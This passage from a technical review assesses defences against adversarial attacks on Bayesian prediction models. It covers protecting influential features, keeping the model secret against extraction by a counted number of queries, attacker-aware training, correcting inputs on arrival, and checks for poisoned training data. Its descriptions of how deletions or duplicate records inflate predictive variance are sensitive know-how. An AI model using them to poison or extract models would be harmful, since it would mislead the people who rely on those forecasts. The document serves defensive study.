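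Arce and colleagues suggest three protective measures, which they describe as partial solutions. The first is to safeguard the most influential features. This idea comes from their attack on the winery's expected profit. When they limited the sum of the absolute changes to the eleven indicators, the search altered only some of them. They did not test the protection, and the attack targeted a point prediction.

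To defend against a fixed-mean attack, an analyst should protect the features that could raise the leverage most along directions that leave the mean unchanged. These may not be the features that most affect the forecast, because an attacker can move a feature with a near-zero coefficient a long way, raising the leverage while barely changing the mean. In a linear model, verifying all features but one blocks an exact fixed-mean attack if the remaining feature has a nonzero coefficient.

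The formulas support reducing correlation between features as a defence, but it has not been convincingly tested. Arce and colleagues infer its value from their experiment with correlated features, but the mean moved in that experiment and the reported result does not fit the set-up. They did not remove the correlation and repeat the attack on the same data. Dropping one of two nearly identical features eliminates the weak direction, but also loses that feature's separate effect on the forecast. A milder option is a stronger prior on the difference between the two coefficients. In the case with 700 records and a correlation of 0.99, raising the prior precision in the weak direction from 1 to 100 increases the shift needed to quadruple the variance from 4.9 units to about 18. Replacing the two features with their sum and difference does not help if the prior changes to match, because the predictions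 stay the same.

This would not stop a poisoner, because the attack by Naveiro and colleagues multiplied the coefficient's variance by about the same factor whatever the correlation.

The evidence for secrecy as a defense is encouraging but limited. Secrecy stopped the fixed-mean attack in the small simulation by Arce and colleagues, but mostly failed on the wine data, where the attacker also wanted to double the mean.

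The model also stays secret only as long as its answers reveal little about it. If a linear model with eleven features and an intercept returns exact predictive means, an attacker can work out all its coefficients from twelve well-chosen queries. If it also returns exact variances, the attacker can work out the variance at every possible input from 78 queries. Rounding the answers, withholding the variance and limiting the number of queries all make this harder.

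### Training for an expected attacker

The most relevant tests of a defence are in Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua's *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025). The paper models the attacker as a probability distribution over altered inputs, given the genuine input, and uses this distribution in two ways.

One defence works during training. For each record, it replaces the usual probability of the outcome with an average over altered versions of the input:

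E[p(y | x*, θ)].

Bayes' rule gives a posterior that favours parameters which still predict the outcome well after an attack alters the inputs. The altered inputs can come from a mixture of known attacks or from a second neural network that learns to produce them. Predictions take no longer than they would without this defence.

The other defence leaves training alone and corrects the input when it arrives. It averages the model's predictions at the training inputs, giving most weight to the inputs that the attacker could most plausibly have turned into the one received. Even when the received input is far from the training data, the prediction is based on points inside that data, which limits what an attacker can gain from high leverage. But the method needs continued access to all the training data and a formula for the attacker's distribution.

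Arce and colleagues tested both defences against the entropy attack described earlier. On the wine data with ε = 2, the results were:

| Network | Typical error, no attack | Typical error, attacked | Negative log-likelihood, no attack | Negative log-likelihood, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.75 | 15.63 | 1.16 | 185.29 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.70 | 1.15 | 20.43 |
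| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 0.74 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.69 |
| Trained on a learned attacker | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Inputs corrected on arrival | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.32 |

Standard adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data without modelling uncertainty about the attacker, helped much less than the new defences. But these results mainly show that the defences protect the mean, because the attack moved the undefended network's mean so far. The training defence with a learned attacker may also have limited the width. With that defence, the negative log-likelihood rose by 0.12, whereas quadrupling the variance of a well-calibrated prediction would have raised it by about 0.32 even without larger errors.

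A test on handwritten digits is less encouraging. The entropy attack left most labels unchanged, lowering the undefended network's accuracy from 96% to 89%, so it was closer to a pure attack on uncertainty. The network trained on a mixture of attacks was 94% accurate under attack, and the one trained against a learned attacker was 93% accurate. But neither defence improved the predicted probabilities, since the negative log-likelihoods under attack were 0.43 and 0.81, compared with 0.41 for the undefended network.

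Correcting inputs on arrival has a cost that matters particularly here. In a worked example with a single feature, Arce and colleagues derive the corrected predictive variance as

σ² + λ²x*²v + τ²(μ² + v).

Let v be the variance of the coefficient, μ its mean, λ the factor by which the correction pulls the received input towards the average, and τ² the remaining uncertainty about the genuine input. Suppose σ² is 1, μ is 2, v is 0.1, and the feature has mean 0 and variance 1. If the defender assumes that an attacker adds noise with variance 1, then λ and τ² are both one half. The predictive variance at an input of 5 is then 3.7 with the correction and 3.5 without it. At an average input, it is 3.05 with the correction and 1 without it. The attacker can gain little, but only because the correction has already tripled the variance at an average input. If the defender instead assumes a noise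 variance of 0.1, the corrected predictive variance is 1.37 at an average input but still 3.44 at an input of 5.

The training defence could also use a fixed-mean variance attack to generate its altered inputs. The defence's objective scores the whole predictive distribution, so it would penalise excess width. Nobody appears to have tried this.

Guarantees need the same scrutiny as test results, because each protects only the output it covers. *Randomised smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority label. Arce and colleagues show that it is a special case of correcting inputs on arrival. It gives a high-probability guarantee for the label, but the confidence may still fall. Certified training fits a model so that a proven bound holds for every permitted input, but that bound may cover only the mean. Patanè and colleagues developed bounds for Gaussian processes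 that do cover the variance, but these measure a trained model's exposure and do not reduce it.

### Checks on the training data

The poisoning studies offer little evidence about defences. Carreau and colleagues assume a defender who does not suspect an attack, and Naveiro and colleagues leave defences against poisoning to future work. The most reliable check, which needs no statistics, is to compare the training set with a log that a separate system keeps of every record when it is created. The comparison reveals any deletion or copy, however carefully the attacker chose it. It fails only if the attacker also controls the log or prevents records from being created.

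A search for exact duplicates is the next step when no log exists. It is effective for data with many continuous measurements, where two genuine records almost never agree in every value. In data with only a few categories, honest duplicates are common and removing them would distort the model. The search does nothing about deletions, as the figures for normally distributed residuals show:

| Budget, as a share of the records | Noise variance multiplied by, with up to one copy of each record | Noise variance multiplied by, with deletions only |
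|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| 23% | 1.48 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 2.05 | 1.86 |

An attacker who can only delete records would have to remove about 34% of them to reach 1.48, the level at which the power-line operator makes a different decision. The duplicate check also stops an attacker who adds many copies of a few outliers, which is by far the easiest way to inflate the noise variance.

The team can detect wider predictions however the attacker changed the records, by keeping a fixed set of reference inputs and comparing their predictive means and variances whenever it retrains the model. With 700 records and normal residuals, the estimated noise variance differs between independent samples by only about 5%, so a rise of 48% would be obvious. The team should compare each new model with an early, trusted version, because eight successive rises of 5% also compound to 48%. This check shows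 when to investigate, but a real change in the world can produce the same result as an attack.

Influence diagnostics measure how easily a result would change if someone removed records from the data. Broderick and colleagues' measure, as Carreau and colleagues describe it, is the smallest share of the data whose removal would reverse a conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues extended the approach to models fitted by MCMC. According to Naveiro and colleagues, these methods compute one influence score per record on the original data and rank the records by score. They cannot detect a deletion that has already happened, because a missing record has no score.

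They may also make a model look safer than it is. Naveiro and colleagues tested an attack that ranks the records once in this way, and note that it is essentially the same calculation when it may only delete records and targets a single posterior average. This is the cruder method that did badly in their variance test, where it could also add copies. On the Meuse soil samples, where the target was the mean, it failed to remove the flooding effect even with 40 deletions, while the better attacks nearly removed it with 20. Searching for missing extremes would not have helped much there, because the deleted samples lay all along the river and included both frequently and rarely flooded sites.

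Anyone who wants to know how exposed a data set is should therefore run the full attack on a trusted copy, with the variance at the relevant inputs as the target. Naveiro and colleagues suggest using their method for such audits. The result is a lower bound on the exposure, because their search may miss the best attack.
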